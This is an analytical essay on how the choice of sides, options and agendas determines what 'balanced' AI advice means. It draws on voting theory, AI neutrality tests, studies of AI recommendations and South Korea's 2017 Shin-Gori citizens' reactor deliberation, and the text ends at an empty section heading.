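# Deciding which positions count as sides when AI advice must be balanced

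## What balance takes for granted

An AI adviser is a chatbot or similar system that people ask for help deciding what to think or do. Many people want it to be balanced on public questions, such as whether to raise a tax or keep cars out of a city centre. In July 2025 the White House mandated "ideologically neutral" AI for all government contractors, and AI companies have been tuning their models against neutrality tests, as Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) recount in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*.

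Balance ordinarily means treating every side fairly, so an instruction to "be balanced" is incomplete until someone names the sides. In a lawsuit, the law defines them as the claimant and the defendant, but public questions rarely come with sides already defined. In *Intensity, Visibility, Direction and Scope*, the American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider (1957) argued that political conflict is not like a college debate in which the opponents agree beforehand on the issues. "The definition of alternatives is the supreme instrument of power", he wrote, and rivals seldom agree on what the issues are because power depends on how they are defined. Influence gained by choosing the options people consider, or the order in which they consider them, is called agenda control.

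### A city with 27 options

Suppose a city council has to decide about traffic in the centre, and the plans before it differ on at least three dimensions. A dimension is any respect in which answers to a public question can differ, and each one here has three levels.

| Dimension | First level | Second level | Third level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may drive in the centre | everyone | residents and deliveries only | no private cars |
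| What the city spends | €10 million | €30 million | €50 million |
| When the plan starts | in one year | in three years | in five years |

An option is a complete course of action, with a value on every dimension, such as "no private cars, €50 million for buses and paving, starting in one year". "Ban cars" is incomplete because it leaves the money and the date open, so nine different options fit it. The table yields 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 options, and an adviser can choose two of them to set against each other in 27 × 26 / 2 = 351 ways. Adding a fourth dimension with three levels, such as who pays (drivers, businesses or all taxpayers), would raise the count to 81 options and 3,240 pairs.

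A position is a view that someone holds, or could hold, about which option is best, together with the reasons for it. The definition includes reasons because people can back the same plan on different grounds. A parent may want the residents-only plan for cleaner air, while a shopkeeper accepts it as the least bad option the council is likely to choose. Researchers who build software to find viewpoints in text often work with stance, which is only a leaning for or against one target. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (Daffara, Padó and Ceron, 2026) sorts 15 such concepts and separates stance from argument, which supplies the reasons. A stance also depends heavily on the wording of the target. A café owner whose lease runs out in four years may oppose a car ban next year but not object to one in five years.

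A position becomes a side when someone includes it in a balanced presentation. The slate is the full list of options, positions or statements that decision-makers see. An adviser is even-handed if it treats every side on the slate equally well in space, quality and tone. An adviser can meet this definition even when the slate is very odd.

The choice of sides also determines where the middle is. Suppose an adviser presents one plan that bans private cars, costs €50 million and takes one year, and another that lets everyone drive, costs €10 million and takes five years. A plan halfway between them would admit only residents and deliveries, cost €30 million and take three years. If both plans banned private cars and differed only in cost and timing, any compromise would ban them too, and if both let everyone drive and differed only in budget, any compromise would keep the cars. The adviser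 could be fair to both sides in each case, but a reader who likes to compromise would choose a different plan each time.

If the levels count as evenly spaced, 19 of the 27 options are the exact midpoint of at least one pair of other options. Only the eight that sit at an end of every row can never be a midpoint. The option in the centre of the table, which looks like the natural compromise, is the midpoint of just 13 of the 351 pairs. Someone who wants a favourite plan to pass for the reasonable middle can therefore usually find two sides to put around it. The middle isn't neutral either, since, as *Toward Political Neutrality in AI*, a brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, points out, moderate opinions between left and right are political positions themselves.

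### Tests that start from a finished list

People who check an answer for balance mostly measure one of three things. The simplest is space, where each of two sides should get about half the words. The second is quality. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains how Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, sends a model paired requests on one topic from two opposing perspectives and checks whether the two replies are similar in depth of analysis, engagement and strength of evidence. The third is approval. Stray and colleagues ask people on each side of an issue whether they approve of an answer, and call it neutral if it wins as much approval as possible while both sides approve of it equally.

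All three calculations need the sides as an input. If the adviser presents the city with two plans that both keep private cars out, gives each 150 words and an equally careful case, and satisfies the supporters of both, the answer passes on space, quality and approval. Residents who want to keep driving get no words, but the tester doesn't count this as unequal space because the tester compares only the sides already chosen. The quality and approval results don't reflect the omission either, because nobody wrote a paired request from the drivers' point of view or gave them their own group in the approval survey. Stray and colleagues, who assumed two principal sides for each issue, acknowledge that "exactly who merits inclusion as a 'side' may itself be contested".

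Coverage is the share of a reference list of viewpoints that an answer includes. It penalises omissions, but someone still has to decide which viewpoints belong on the list. An answer that includes three of four listed viewpoints has a coverage of 75%. If four more viewpoints that the answer omits are added to the list, its coverage drops to 37.5%. For this reason, Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of research on AI systems that represent disagreement, ask who proposed the viewpoints on such a list, who judged them defensible, and what happened when those judges disagreed.

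### Splitting and merging

People who agree on which views are relevant can still disagree on how many sides those views make. Suppose an adviser lists two sides, "keep the centre open" and "no private cars", and gives each half the space. The adviser then splits the second side into three, because opponents of cars disagree over whether a ban should come in one year, three years or five. Each of the four sides now gets a quarter of the space, so the anti-car camp has three quarters of the answer, although no resident has changed their mind. In general, if space is divided equally, a camp listed as *m* sides alongside *n* others receives *m*/(*m* + *n*) of it.

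Merging positions, by contrast, reduces their combined share. Suppose an adviser gives a third of its space to each of three positions on cars in the centre, which are open to everyone, residents and deliveries only, and no private cars. If it merges the last two into one side called "restrict cars", the open-centre camp's share rises from a third to a half without any new argument, and the other two camps' combined share falls from two thirds to a half. Merging can also put opponents on the same side. If the council holds a referendum on the residents-only plan, the "no" side will include drivers who think the plan goes too far and cyclists who think it doesn't go nearly far enough. An adviser that gives "no" half the space must still decide which of them speaks for it.

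The wording of the positions does not settle whether the car ban is one side or three. A clean-air campaigner may see the three dates as details of a single demand, while for the café owner with the four-year lease they are the whole issue. If an adviser divides its answer equally among the sides, the count determines how much space each one gets. Space is not the same as influence, though, and an alert reader may discount three near-identical paragraphs as one.

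The obvious fix is to weight sides by how many people hold them. If half the city wants cars out and that half splits into three variants, the variants together still get half the space. Wu and Bodhwani accept such weighting only where the groups properly divide up the population and the weights match their real shares, and they add that reweighting can never restore a view that is missing from the list. Weighting would also give a position held by one resident in twenty only one sentence in twenty, which many people would not call balanced. And someone has to measure the shares, usually with a survey, where respondents cannot choose an answer that wasn't offered.

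Listing all 27 options would avoid having to choose among them, but at 80 words each they would take about 2,160 words, even without the competing reasons for each. Stray and colleagues conclude that some positions must be left out because answers would otherwise be overwhelmingly long, which raises the problem of where to set the threshold for leaving one out. A better idea is to present dimensions instead of options. The table above needs only nine entries to cover all 27 plans, and readers can combine these entries into the plan they prefer. This reduces the adviser's influence over the result, but it hides how the dimensions interact (a ban with €50 million for new buses is very different from a ban with €10 million). Someone must also still choose the rows. If no row covers who pays, that question will be left out of the discussion, however fairly the adviser fills in the rest.

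### Who could fix the sides

There are at least seven candidates for the job, and they would not give the city the same slate.

- The AI itself can make up the list as it writes. This is what happens when nobody else has done it, and the user generally sees the finished sides without the reasons for choosing them.
- The developer can choose, through training, standing instructions and the topics on which it tests a model. Anthropic tested its models on 150 topics, mostly from current US politics, while acknowledging that there is no agreed definition of political bias. OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework.
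- The state can do it by law or by contract, or simply by printing a question on a ballot paper. A bare demand for neutrality, on the other hand, leaves the naming of sides to whoever has to comply.
- Organised camps can nominate themselves. The chamber of commerce and the cyclists' union will both turn up at the town hall. Commuters from the next town, who have no association and no vote in the city, probably won't.
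- Experts can set the rules. For *NewsBench* (2026), a set of tests of how AI systems report the news, interviewed experts converged on a flowchart that sorts each question by type (factual, loaded or open-ended, for instance) before applying a standard of neutrality for that type.
- A survey of the population can supply the sides. Stray and colleagues favour a rule under which a position earns a place when enough people hold it, and describe this as representing people rather than ideas. A good plan that nobody has yet thought of would not qualify.
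- The user can decide, openly or without noticing. Anthropic lets customers who build on its models configure them to reflect their own perspectives. But a person who types "should we ban cars from the centre?" has also drawn up a slate, with two sides and one dimension.

Some researchers think none of these candidates should be asked for a list of viewpoints. In *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026) object that it is unclear what counts as a "reasonable" viewpoint and for whom, that lists become outdated as circumstances change, and that a list separates views from the social situations that produce them. They would have an AI system reason from roles instead. In a hospital these might be the clinician, the administrator and the patient advocate, each with particular duties and a particular idea of what counts as a good reason. For the city, they could be a bus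 driver, a shop owner and a wheelchair user. Roles would probably give richer answers than a bare "for" or "against", because each role brings its own concerns. But someone still has to choose the roles, and this selection for the city leaves out the night-shift nurse who drives in from the suburbs. Ratto and colleagues treat the selection of roles as a governance decision, which a system should not simply infer from the user's text.

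### Why an AI adviser is not an editor

Newspaper editors and writers of voter guides were deciding whose views to include long before AI. Wikipedia's volunteer editors face the same problem whenever they decide that a view is too marginal to include, but they work on one article at a time. They can argue for weeks about a single sentence, and the argument stays on a public page where a newcomer can reopen it. Stray and colleagues point out that an AI system has to respond to arbitrary questions, which makes the decision about whom to include more complex.

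The AI adviser has to choose which positions to present immediately, for a question that may never have been asked in quite that form. People may ask about the city's traffic in terms of air quality, shop closures or a disabled parent's hospital visits, and each wording suggests a different set of sides. Expert committees and population surveys are too slow to consult on each new question, so they can contribute only general rules that the system then applies by itself.

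A mistake can do more harm at scale. An editor who forgets the suburban commuters misinforms the readers of one newspaper, and some of those commuters will write in. A widely used model can repeat the same omission in a very large number of private conversations, mostly with people who have no reason to suspect that a side is missing. Ratto and colleagues propose that systems record why they brought in a given role, what they assumed in doing so and whether anyone contested it. An outsider could then at least look up who was included.

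## The flying club vote: how the list of options can decide the result

In the 1970s a large flying club in the United States had to decide which aircraft its members would share. Earlier discussions had reduced the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred. Members disagreed strongly about the ones that remained, and the club had a single meeting to choose one by majority vote. Two members, the economist Charles Plott and the legal scholar Michael Levine, had their own preferences and, as they wrote in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), "an opportunity to shape the agenda".

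A club choosing from five aircraft models can make up 330 different fleets of seven. No meeting can debate 330 proposals one by one, so somebody has to break the choice into smaller questions, such as how many aircraft to own or whether to buy any large ones. Each vote then eliminates every fleet that doesn't fit the winning answer. Levine and Plott designed an agenda to lead to the kind of fleet they wanted, and the club chose that kind of fleet without their having to change anyone's mind about aircraft.

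One meeting proves little, since the club might have picked the same fleet under any agenda, so the two men also ran several series of experiments. In *On Using the Agenda to Influence Group Decisions*, Levine and Plott (1975) claimed that how options are grouped has a major influence on what a group chooses, and that this influence is regular enough to model mathematically. They later divided this work between a law review article, *Agenda Influence and Its Implications* (1977), and the 1978 paper, where they conclude from the experiments that the club's decision "cannot be dismissed as accidental". They limit the claim to "a range of circumstances" whose boundaries they had not yet found. They could also probably guess what the other members wanted because they belonged to the club, whereas a stranger drawing up the same agenda could not have.

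### How a popular option loses

A smaller, invented club shows how the grouping of options can matter so much. It has 100 members and three possible fleets.

| Members | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | small aircraft only | mixed | large aircraft only |
| 35 | large aircraft only | mixed | small aircraft only |
| 25 | mixed | small aircraft only | large aircraft only |

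The mixed fleet would beat small aircraft by 60 votes to 40 and large aircraft by 65 to 35. But a chair can eliminate it by first asking, "Do we want one kind of aircraft or a mixture?" If members vote for whichever answer includes their favourite, 75 choose one kind and only 25 choose a mixture. Small aircraft then beat large ones by 65 to 35, and the club ends up with a fleet that 60 of its members like less than the mixed one.

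If the chair had opened with "Do we want any large aircraft?", 60 members would have said yes, and the mixed fleet would then have beaten the large-only fleet by 65 to 35. Both opening questions sound reasonable. The chair could word either one neutrally, give each answer the same speaking time, and still decide which fleet the club buys through the choice of opening question.

Members choose between groups of options in different ways. One may vote for the group that contains their favourite, another who dreads flying large aircraft may vote against any group that includes a large-only fleet, and a third may compare the groups by how good their options are on average. Plott and Levine allowed for this by assuming that each voter follows one of several decision rules with some probability. An agenda designer who uses such a model has to estimate how many voters follow each rule, and may not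 get the intended result if the estimate is wrong.

Members can also defend themselves by looking ahead. If the 35 who want only large aircraft realise that "one kind" will end in a small fleet, they will vote for "a mixture" at the start, and the mixed fleet will win by 60 to 40. Many theorists concluded from such reasoning that an agenda setter has little power over people who vote strategically. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, a 1987 article in the *American Political Science Review*, objects that these theorists had considered only one special type of agenda, the amendment agenda. Congress and other bodies often use other types, and when these are included, agendas have more influence even over strategic voters. Votes taken in steps are also common outside parliaments. *No Way Out* (2025), a theoretical paper on how outsiders can exploit such votes, mentions academic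 committees, international negotiations and boardrooms.

A chatbot that narrows down a choice through a series of questions uses the same kind of agenda. A single user with a clear favourite is fairly safe from its influence, because they can keep picking the answer that includes their favourite. The agenda can still sway a family or committee that answers by majority, or a person who turned to the chatbot because they didn't yet know the options.

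### Majorities that go round in a circle

In the invented club, one fleet could beat each of the others head to head. Sometimes no option can. Take three councillors, Ann, Ben and Cara, who have money for a park, a library or a swimming pool:

- Ann prefers the park to the library and the library to the pool.
- Ben prefers the library to the pool and the pool to the park.
- Cara prefers the pool to the park and the park to the library.

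The park beats the library with the votes of Ann and Cara, the library beats the pool with the votes of Ann and Ben, and the pool beats the park with the votes of Ben and Cara. This is a majority cycle, in which the group has no consistent ranking even though each councillor does. A chair who wants the park can hold the vote between the library and the pool first, which the library wins, and then put the library against the park. If the first vote were between the pool and the park, the library would win overall, and if it were between the park and the library, the pool would.

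An adviser to the council could decide the result without choosing an order, just by leaving one option out of a report that is completely fair to the other two. If the report covers the park and the library, the council chooses the park. If it covers the library and the pool, the council chooses the library, and if it covers the pool and the park, the council chooses the pool.

Cycles are impossible when options differ on a single dimension, such as total spending, and each voter likes an option less the further it lies from their ideal. The ideal of the median voter, who has as many voters on one side as on the other, then beats every alternative. With a second dimension, cycles are almost always possible. The American political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that, when voters judge plans by their distance from an ideal point, a series of majority votes can lead from any plan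 to any other, unless the ideal points balance exactly around one plan.

As an example, Ann, Ben and Cara now decide how many millions to spend on parks and libraries. Ann wants 4 for parks and 4 for libraries, Ben wants 8 and 4, and Cara wants 6 and 8. The table shows the distance from each councillor's ideal to four successive plans, so each councillor prefers plans with lower numbers.

| Parks, libraries | Ann | Ben | Cara | Who prefers it to the previous plan |
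|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 3.0 | (starting point) |
| 8, 6 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 2.8 | Ben and Cara |
| 4, 8 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 2.0 | Ann and Cara |
| 4, 1 | 3.0 | 5.0 | 7.3 | Ann and Ben |

Each new plan wins by two votes to one, but after three votes all three councillors are worse off than at the start. They would unanimously return to the first plan if anyone proposed it again. The trick therefore needs a chair who knows everyone's ideals, picks every challenger and can stop the voting at the right moment, as well as councillors who never look ahead. Looking ahead does not always protect voters, though. In later models, a single chair has successive chances to propose changes to voters who foresee what is coming. With three or more dimensions, the chair can still replace almost any plan except the chair's own favourite with one that the chair and a majority both prefer.

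### Riker's new dimensions and Mackie's objection

The political scientist William Riker drew a theory of politics from results like McKelvey's. He coined the word "heresthetic" for the art of winning by rearranging the choice instead of persuading anyone. One of its main techniques is to introduce a new dimension that splits the winning side. In a passage quoted in *An Intellectual Odyssey*, Riker calls "the things people talk about as possible subjects for group decision" a "misty swamp", from which politicians form the much smaller set of issues that get considered.

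Riker retold the flying club's story in *The Art of Political Manipulation* (1986). He also analyzed a 1956 bill to fund school buildings with federal money. Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, proposed an amendment to deny the money to states that kept their schools segregated, which made a dispute about spending also a dispute about civil rights. On Riker's reading, the House of Representatives had three blocs with the same rankings as Ann, Ben and Cara. Northern Democrats liked the amended bill best and no bill least. Southern Democrats wanted the original bill, but preferred no bill to the amended one. Many Republicans wanted no bill, but preferred the amended version to the original. The House adopted Powell's amendment and then rejected the amended bill.

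Nurmi's *On Riker's Theory of Political Succession* (1983) describes disequilibrium, strategic voting and agenda manipulation as the features that Riker considered pervasive in politics. The political theorist Gerry Mackie disagrees that they are pervasive. In *Democracy Defended* (2003), he re-examined Riker's historical cases and argued that the record does not support the supposed cycles, and that cycles of any practical importance are very rare. The school bill shows why such disputes are hard to settle. After amending the bill, the House never chose between the original version and no bill, so anyone who claims a cycle has to infer one of the three majorities.

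Legislatures are also much more stable than McKelvey's theorem might suggest. One reason may be that their members disagree mostly along one dimension, which makes cycles less likely. Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal studied two centuries of votes in Congress and found that a single left–right dimension accounts for most of them. Kenneth Shepsle offered a different explanation in 1979. In his model, each committee has a monopoly on proposals in its own field, so most of the plans that could upset the existing policy never reach a vote. If Shepsle is right, legislatures are stable partly because agenda control is strong. Poole and Rosenthal could also study only the votes that somebody allowed to take place, so their finding provides little evidence about dimensions of disagreement that never reached a vote.

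Mackie's criticism seems to rule out the general claims that majority decisions are meaningless and that a clever chair can get any result. But an agenda setter can greatly influence the result even when majority preferences don't form a cycle.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, analysed a vote on a single dimension, public spending, where McKelvey's chains can't arise. Only one official, such as a school superintendent who sincerely believes in better schools, can propose a budget, and that official wants the largest one voters will accept. If voters reject the proposal, spending reverts to a level fixed by law, the status quo.

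Suppose the status quo is 20, the median voter's ideal is 50, and voters dislike overspending and underspending equally. A proposal of 79 is 29 away from the median voter's ideal, while the status quo is 30 away, so the median voter accepts 79. Everyone who wants to spend more than 49.5 does too, and together they are a majority. Most voters would prefer 50 to 79, but nobody has offered them 50. With a median ideal of *m* and a lower status quo of *q*, the official can get any amount up to just below 2*m* − *q*.

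The worse the status quo, the more the official can extract. If rejection meant no school budget at all, voters would accept 99, and if it meant 40, they would accept no more than 59. Romer and Rosenthal point out that, oddly, most voters may be better off if officials can raise some tax without asking them, because officials who could already spend 40 would have much less to threaten voters with. In Oregon, the amount a school board could levy without a vote depended on the district's spending in 1916, increased by 6% a year. This amount varied widely between districts and had no connection with current budgets, so two towns that wanted the same schools could be left with very different budgets if they voted no.

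Suppose an AI adviser describes the same choice to a reader whose ideal is 50. It treats staying at 20 and going up to 79 even-handedly, and the reader still chooses 79. If it had added a plan for 50, the reader would have chosen that, with the other two descriptions unchanged. This can happen without the adviser being biased toward a large budget. It may have taken both figures from news reports about the official's proposal, and so repeated the official's choice of options.

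A reader who isn't restricted to the two plans could choose the midpoint, 49.5, which is almost exactly the reader's ideal. But this works only because 20 and 79 are nearly the same distance from that ideal. As with the city's traffic plans, a different pair would have a different midpoint.

People are drawn to the middle option even when nobody asks them to compromise. Itamar Simonson and Amos Tversky showed this in 1992 with cameras. When they offered a model for about $170 and a better one for about $240, people split evenly between them. When they added a third model at about $470, 57% chose the $240 camera, 22% the cheapest and 21% the most expensive. Among people who chose one of the original two, the $240 camera's share rose from 50% to 72%. Researchers call this the compromise effect. It gives an adviser a second way to influence a reader, since a budget of 50 looks extravagant next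 to 10 and 30 but moderate next to 20 and 80. The effect is probably weaker for taxes or abortion, because people usually have firmer views on those than on cameras. It should matter most on unfamiliar questions, where people are also more likely to want advice.

### AI systems that add options

Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, tested what happens when an AI system adds an option of its own. They recruited 192 people in the United States, aged 18 to 28, and asked each to name an important decision they were unsure about, in the form "Should I do A or B?" Most decisions concerned education, careers or moving. The researchers then randomly assigned the participants to five groups.

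One group of 37 thought the decision over in their usual way. The others talked for at least seven minutes with one or more AI-generated versions of themselves, 30 years older, with an aged face and a copy of their voice. Each older self had chosen one of the options and described how life had turned out. Some participants met only the self who had chosen A, some met only the self who had chosen B, and 38 met both. Another 40 met both and a third self, who had chosen an option C that the system had created from the participant's stated goals and values. For someone torn between medicine and engineering who also loved teaching, C might be a professorship in bioengineering.

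Afterwards, 20.0% of the people who had met the third self chose C, while 2.7% of the control group chose anything other than A or B. That is eight people against one, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.019), but the numbers are too small to estimate the size of the effect precisely. The system also presented C through an older self with a face and a voice, who portrayed it as going well, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of adding an option from the effect of promoting it. However, the researchers had designed the older selves for A and B to portray those paths as going well too. The presentation was therefore even-handed by the usual standard, yet one in five of the people shown C chose it after the AI had added it to the options.

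Presenting both sides also changed people's choices. In the group that met both A and B, 34.2% switched from one of their options to the other, compared with 10.8% of the control group. They switched in both directions, so the presentation did not favour one side overall. Meeting a single older self also seemed to move people towards that self's choice, but those differences were not statistically significant.

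Poonsiriwong and colleagues regard the uptake of C as an expansion of human choice, and it may well be one for a student who had never thought of combining two interests, but it is also agenda control. Whether that was good for the eight people depends on whether C suited them, which can't be measured minutes after the conversation.

### Options that never come up

Omissions are harder to study because an answer doesn't show what it leaves out. Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for shopping advice in *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to recommend products in five categories, including cordless drills, cat food and hiking jackets. Before the main test, they listed competing brands in each category, mostly from market data. A list drawn from the models' answers would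 have left out any brands the models never recommend. They also added some brands that had come up in trial runs with the models, so the list was not wholly independent.

The same question can produce different brands in a different order, so the researchers put each request to each model many times, with web search turned off. They calculated how often each brand appeared and how high it ranked. A brand that appears in 30 of 100 answers has a recommendation probability of 30%. The models left out many established brands, and the brands they ranked highly were not simply the most popular ones. High ranks correlated with heavy online search and discussion, but the data can't show whether one caused the other.

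When the researchers described a shopper's needs, the models named different brands. When they supplied a brand's distinctive selling points, a model could often name a brand that it had left out before. Malthouse and colleagues did not measure what shoppers went on to buy, and they studied cat food rather than public policy. But if policy advice works in a similar way, a model may be able to describe an option well and still never mention it to a user who asks a general question. Two users who ask the same question may also get different lists of options.

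### When people can add their own options

The official in Romer and Rosenthal's model has power because no one else can make proposals. If any voter could propose 50, the plan for 79 would lose, and so would every other plan that the median voter likes less than 50. When plans differ on several dimensions, letting anyone make proposals does not guarantee a stable result in theory, because a new proposal can nearly always beat the current one. Morris Fiorina and Plott, the economist from the flying club, reported more encouraging results in 1978 from experiments in which members of five-person committees could propose any point on a two-dimensional board. Even when the members' preferences left no plan that could beat all the others, the committees' choices clustered together.

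A chatbot's user always has this freedom, and can type "What about 50?" or "What else could we do?" That is an advantage over Oregon's voters, who could only say yes or no. "What about 50?" works well for a budget, where anyone can think of a number between two others. When the plans differ in kind, a missing one is much harder to name, and the study of brands suggests that a model may need a fairly specific cue to bring it up. A user can ask "What else could we do?" without knowing what is missing, but then the same model draws up the second list too. People don't readily come up with new options on their own either. Of the 37 young adults who thought over their decisions without an AI system, only one settled on something other than the two options they had brought.

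## South Korea's reactor deliberation: organised camps as the sides

In 2017 a panel of 471 South Korean citizens decided whether to finish two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Gori 5 and 6, on the country's south-east coast. A state commission organised the process, but the sides largely defined themselves, because two coalitions wrote the briefing book, supplied the speakers and bargained over the rules. One coalition wanted to resume construction and the other wanted to stop it for good.

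### Who set the question

Moon Jae-in had promised to scrap the reactors when he ran for president. After taking office in May 2017, he backed away from it amid strong protests, as *South Korea to push ahead with nuclear power plants* (2017) recounts. The project was nearly 30% complete and had cost 1.6 trillion won ($1.4 billion). In June he said he would follow a "social consensus" instead, and his cabinet decided to suspend the work and hand the question to a commission.

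The fullest account is 주, 이 and 박 (2019), *공론화위원회 발전방안 연구*, a Hanyang University study that draws on the commission's white paper and on the report of a separate committee that checked the commission's work. Neither camp had asked for a deliberation, and the government announced one without consulting either. A prime minister's decree then required the commission to obtain a result on whether to stop building the two reactors, so citizens could choose only between stopping and continuing. They could not choose to finish one reactor, or to finish both and close older ones early. Jang Jae-yeon, a critic of the process, argued the same year that the second option would still allow the government to pursue its phase-out.

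The camps had some say over who became commissioners. Academic and professional bodies nominated candidates, and organisations on either side could strike out names. The government then picked eight commissioners from the 17 remaining candidates and chose the chair on its own.

### How two coalitions became the sides

The commission sorted the interested parties into supporters and opponents of construction, then split the supporters into those who accepted the deliberation and those who rejected it. It chose representatives based on their influence and willingness to take part. On 17 August it gave them official standing in a consultation council, after the opponents had complained that the commission had met three times but never with the parties.

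Citizens' Action, a coalition of about 900 civic groups, argued for stopping construction. Some of its members had wanted to boycott the process, which they regarded as a broken promise. The Korea Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, and the Korean Nuclear Society, an association of researchers and engineers, led the camp that wanted construction to resume.

Many of the reactors' neighbours were not on the council. Residents of Ulju county had organised in May to defend the project, which they said they had invited to bring local development. They and the plant operator's union stayed outside the deliberation. In September, *'신고리 5,6호기 건설 재개 촉구 범국민대회'개최* (2017), a press release from the residents' committee, announced a rally in Seoul against the commission, which the committee considered unjust and illegal. The resume camp wanted about 150 people from within five kilometres of the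 site to join the citizens' panel. The commission refused because this would have given one locality too much weight, but it did arrange a video about the views of nearby residents and young people.

### A briefing book with two authors

Each camp was to write its own part of the briefing book and then challenge anything it thought false in the other's. The commission wanted both parts to follow the same list of topics so that readers could compare them point by point. Neither camp liked this plan, which resembles the idea of presenting dimensions instead of options. According to an account from inside the stop camp that 주 and colleagues quote, costs and the money already spent were awkward subjects for that camp, while the environment and duties to future generations were awkward for its opponents. Each camp wanted to make its own case and leave out the topics that favoured the other.

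On 15 September, the day before the citizens first met, the stop camp, Citizens' Action, threatened to withdraw, accusing the commission of going back on the agreed principles for the book. In *시민행동 측은 국민을 대표하는 시민참여단에 대한 예의를 지키고* (2017), the resume camp's delegation replied that both sides had settled those principles a week earlier and had recognised each other as representatives since July. It asked who would be left for Citizens' Action to deliberate with if the group now rejected the resume delegation.

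Nine days later the resume camp made its own threat. Its delegation warned in *국민과 시민참여단의 알 권리를 보장하라* (2017) that two regional debates, a television debate and a lecture recording might have to be cancelled or postponed. At the request of the camp's opponents, the commission had asked the government to stop the state-owned plant operator and publicly funded research institutes from campaigning for the reactors, and the delegation objected that most of its experts worked for such bodies. The camp stayed away from one regional debate, and the commission later accepted that researchers from the institutes could take part.

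Threatening to leave seems to have worked for both camps. The resume delegation says that the stop camp half rewrote its own draft after reading the resume camp's text, and that the delegation tolerated this. The checking committee also reported late submission and changes of this kind, which the commission had no legal means to prevent. As a result, the citizens' books went out on 28 September instead of 16 September, leaving them about two weeks to study instead of the usual four.

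The camps also disagreed about the facts. The stop camp would not let outsiders check its arguments, so ten experts checked only the data and sources that the book cited. Where the camps still disagreed, they were supposed to print the objection as a note. The Korean Nuclear Society, in *원칙과 공정성을 지키지 못한 시민참여단 숙의자료 유감* (2017), counted 19 objections to the stop camp's text, of which two led to changes, five appeared as notes and 12 had no effect. The society was a party to the dispute, and not all its objections concerned errors. For example, it wanted to remove testimony from Svetlana Alexievich's book about Chernobyl, which it called a novel. But it had found a real weakness in letting camps portray themselves. Each camp can be happy with its own chapter while the reader cannot tell which of two incompatible figures is right. During the final forum, citizens demanded that the speakers establish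 who was correct before continuing.

### Equal time, unequal organisations

The forum lasted three days in October and gave each camp equal time. Each had 65 minutes for its talks: 25 for the general case, 15 on safety and the environment, 15 on electricity supply and cost, and 10 to close.

The checking committee nevertheless criticised the commission for a serious imbalance in expertise. Seven of the resume camp's ten panellists came from universities or research institutes and three from the plant operator, and nearly all were nuclear specialists. Half of the stop camp's twelve were academics, and the rest were campaigners, members of political organisations, a financial analyst and a local resident. Yun Sun-jin, a scholar whose reply 주 and colleagues report, saw nothing wrong with non-experts supplying information in a process meant to take decisions out of the hands of officials and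 experts. Yun thought the problem was poor preparation by a loose alliance of 900 groups. A leading campaigner from the stop camp later agreed, conceding that the other side had trained its speakers while Citizens' Action relied on whatever each individual could do.

Under either explanation, having each camp present its own side creates a difficulty, because citizens judge the position partly by the organisation behind it. A well-funded industry will usually present its case better than a coalition put together over a summer.

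### What the citizens decided

The commission first surveyed 20,006 people by telephone. It then chose 500 of those willing to take part to form a panel balanced by sex, age and opinion on the reactors, and 471 stayed to the end. The commission published results on how opinion changed.

| Survey | Resume | Stop | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, by telephone | 36.6% | 27.6% | 35.8% |
| Third, at the start of the forum | 44.7% | 30.7% | 24.6% |
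| Fourth, at the end of the forum | 57.2% | 39.4% | 3.3% |
| Fourth, when everyone had to choose | 59.5% | 40.5% | – |

Of the 471 participants, 276 gave the same answer in the first and fourth surveys. Another 23 moved from stop to resume, and 10 went the other way. The 161 who started undecided split almost evenly, 81 for resuming and 73 for stopping, so the resume camp's existing lead widened during the deliberation. Participants learned a good deal about energy, but the checking committee found no link between learning more and changing one's mind, so it would not credit the shift to deliberation.

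### A combination that neither camp offered

The final survey also asked what should happen to nuclear power in general. 53.2% wanted to reduce it, 35.5% to keep it at its current level and 9.7% to expand it. A majority therefore wanted the country to rely less on nuclear power, although a majority also wanted to finish the two reactors. Neither camp had argued for doing both. The stop camp had argued for cancelling the two reactors as part of phasing out nuclear power, and the resume camp had argued for finishing them and for a future in which nuclear power would help to pay for renewable energy.

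The two majorities add up to 112.7%, so at least 12.7% of the panel, or about 60 people, must have chosen both answers, and at most 53.2% can have done so. The results therefore don't show whether most of the citizens held that combination. Even the minimum is more than a fifth of those who voted to resume. If "finish these two, then reduce" had been a separate answer and everyone who chose both had taken it, plain "resume" would have received no more than 46.8%. The reactors would still have gone ahead, because a majority wanted them finished on one set of terms or the other. The narrow question therefore had more effect on what the victory seemed to mean than on whether the reactors were finished.

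People read a great deal into the survey result. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, headed its statement *South Korean public gives strong support for construction of new reactors* (2017). Japanese media reported that the public had rejected the phase-out, according to Isozaki's *韓国におけるエネルギー政策転換と「民意」* (2018). Isozaki concluded instead that participants cared most about safety and wanted less nuclear power, but probably chose to finish the reactors because they thought the country could not switch to other sources straight away. President Moon acted on both answers by restarting construction and ruling out any other new reactors, as World Nuclear News reported in *South Korean president accepts public decision*.

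The commission had recommended reducing nuclear power, and opposition politicians and nuclear academics accused it of exceeding its remit. The decree's statement of purpose supports them, since it mentions only whether to stop construction of the two reactors. But another clause let the commission take up anything its chair thought necessary for deliberating on that question. The commission had also insisted since the summer that it was an advisory body, which would pass on the public's views and leave the decision to the government. This is a good defence of asking the wider question and publishing the answers, since nobody would otherwise have known about the second majority, but a weaker defence of turning the answers into a recommendation. The camps had prepared their cases on two particular reactors, "reduce" could mean anything from closing one old plant to closing them all, and the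 government already wanted a reduction.

### The case for letting camps define themselves

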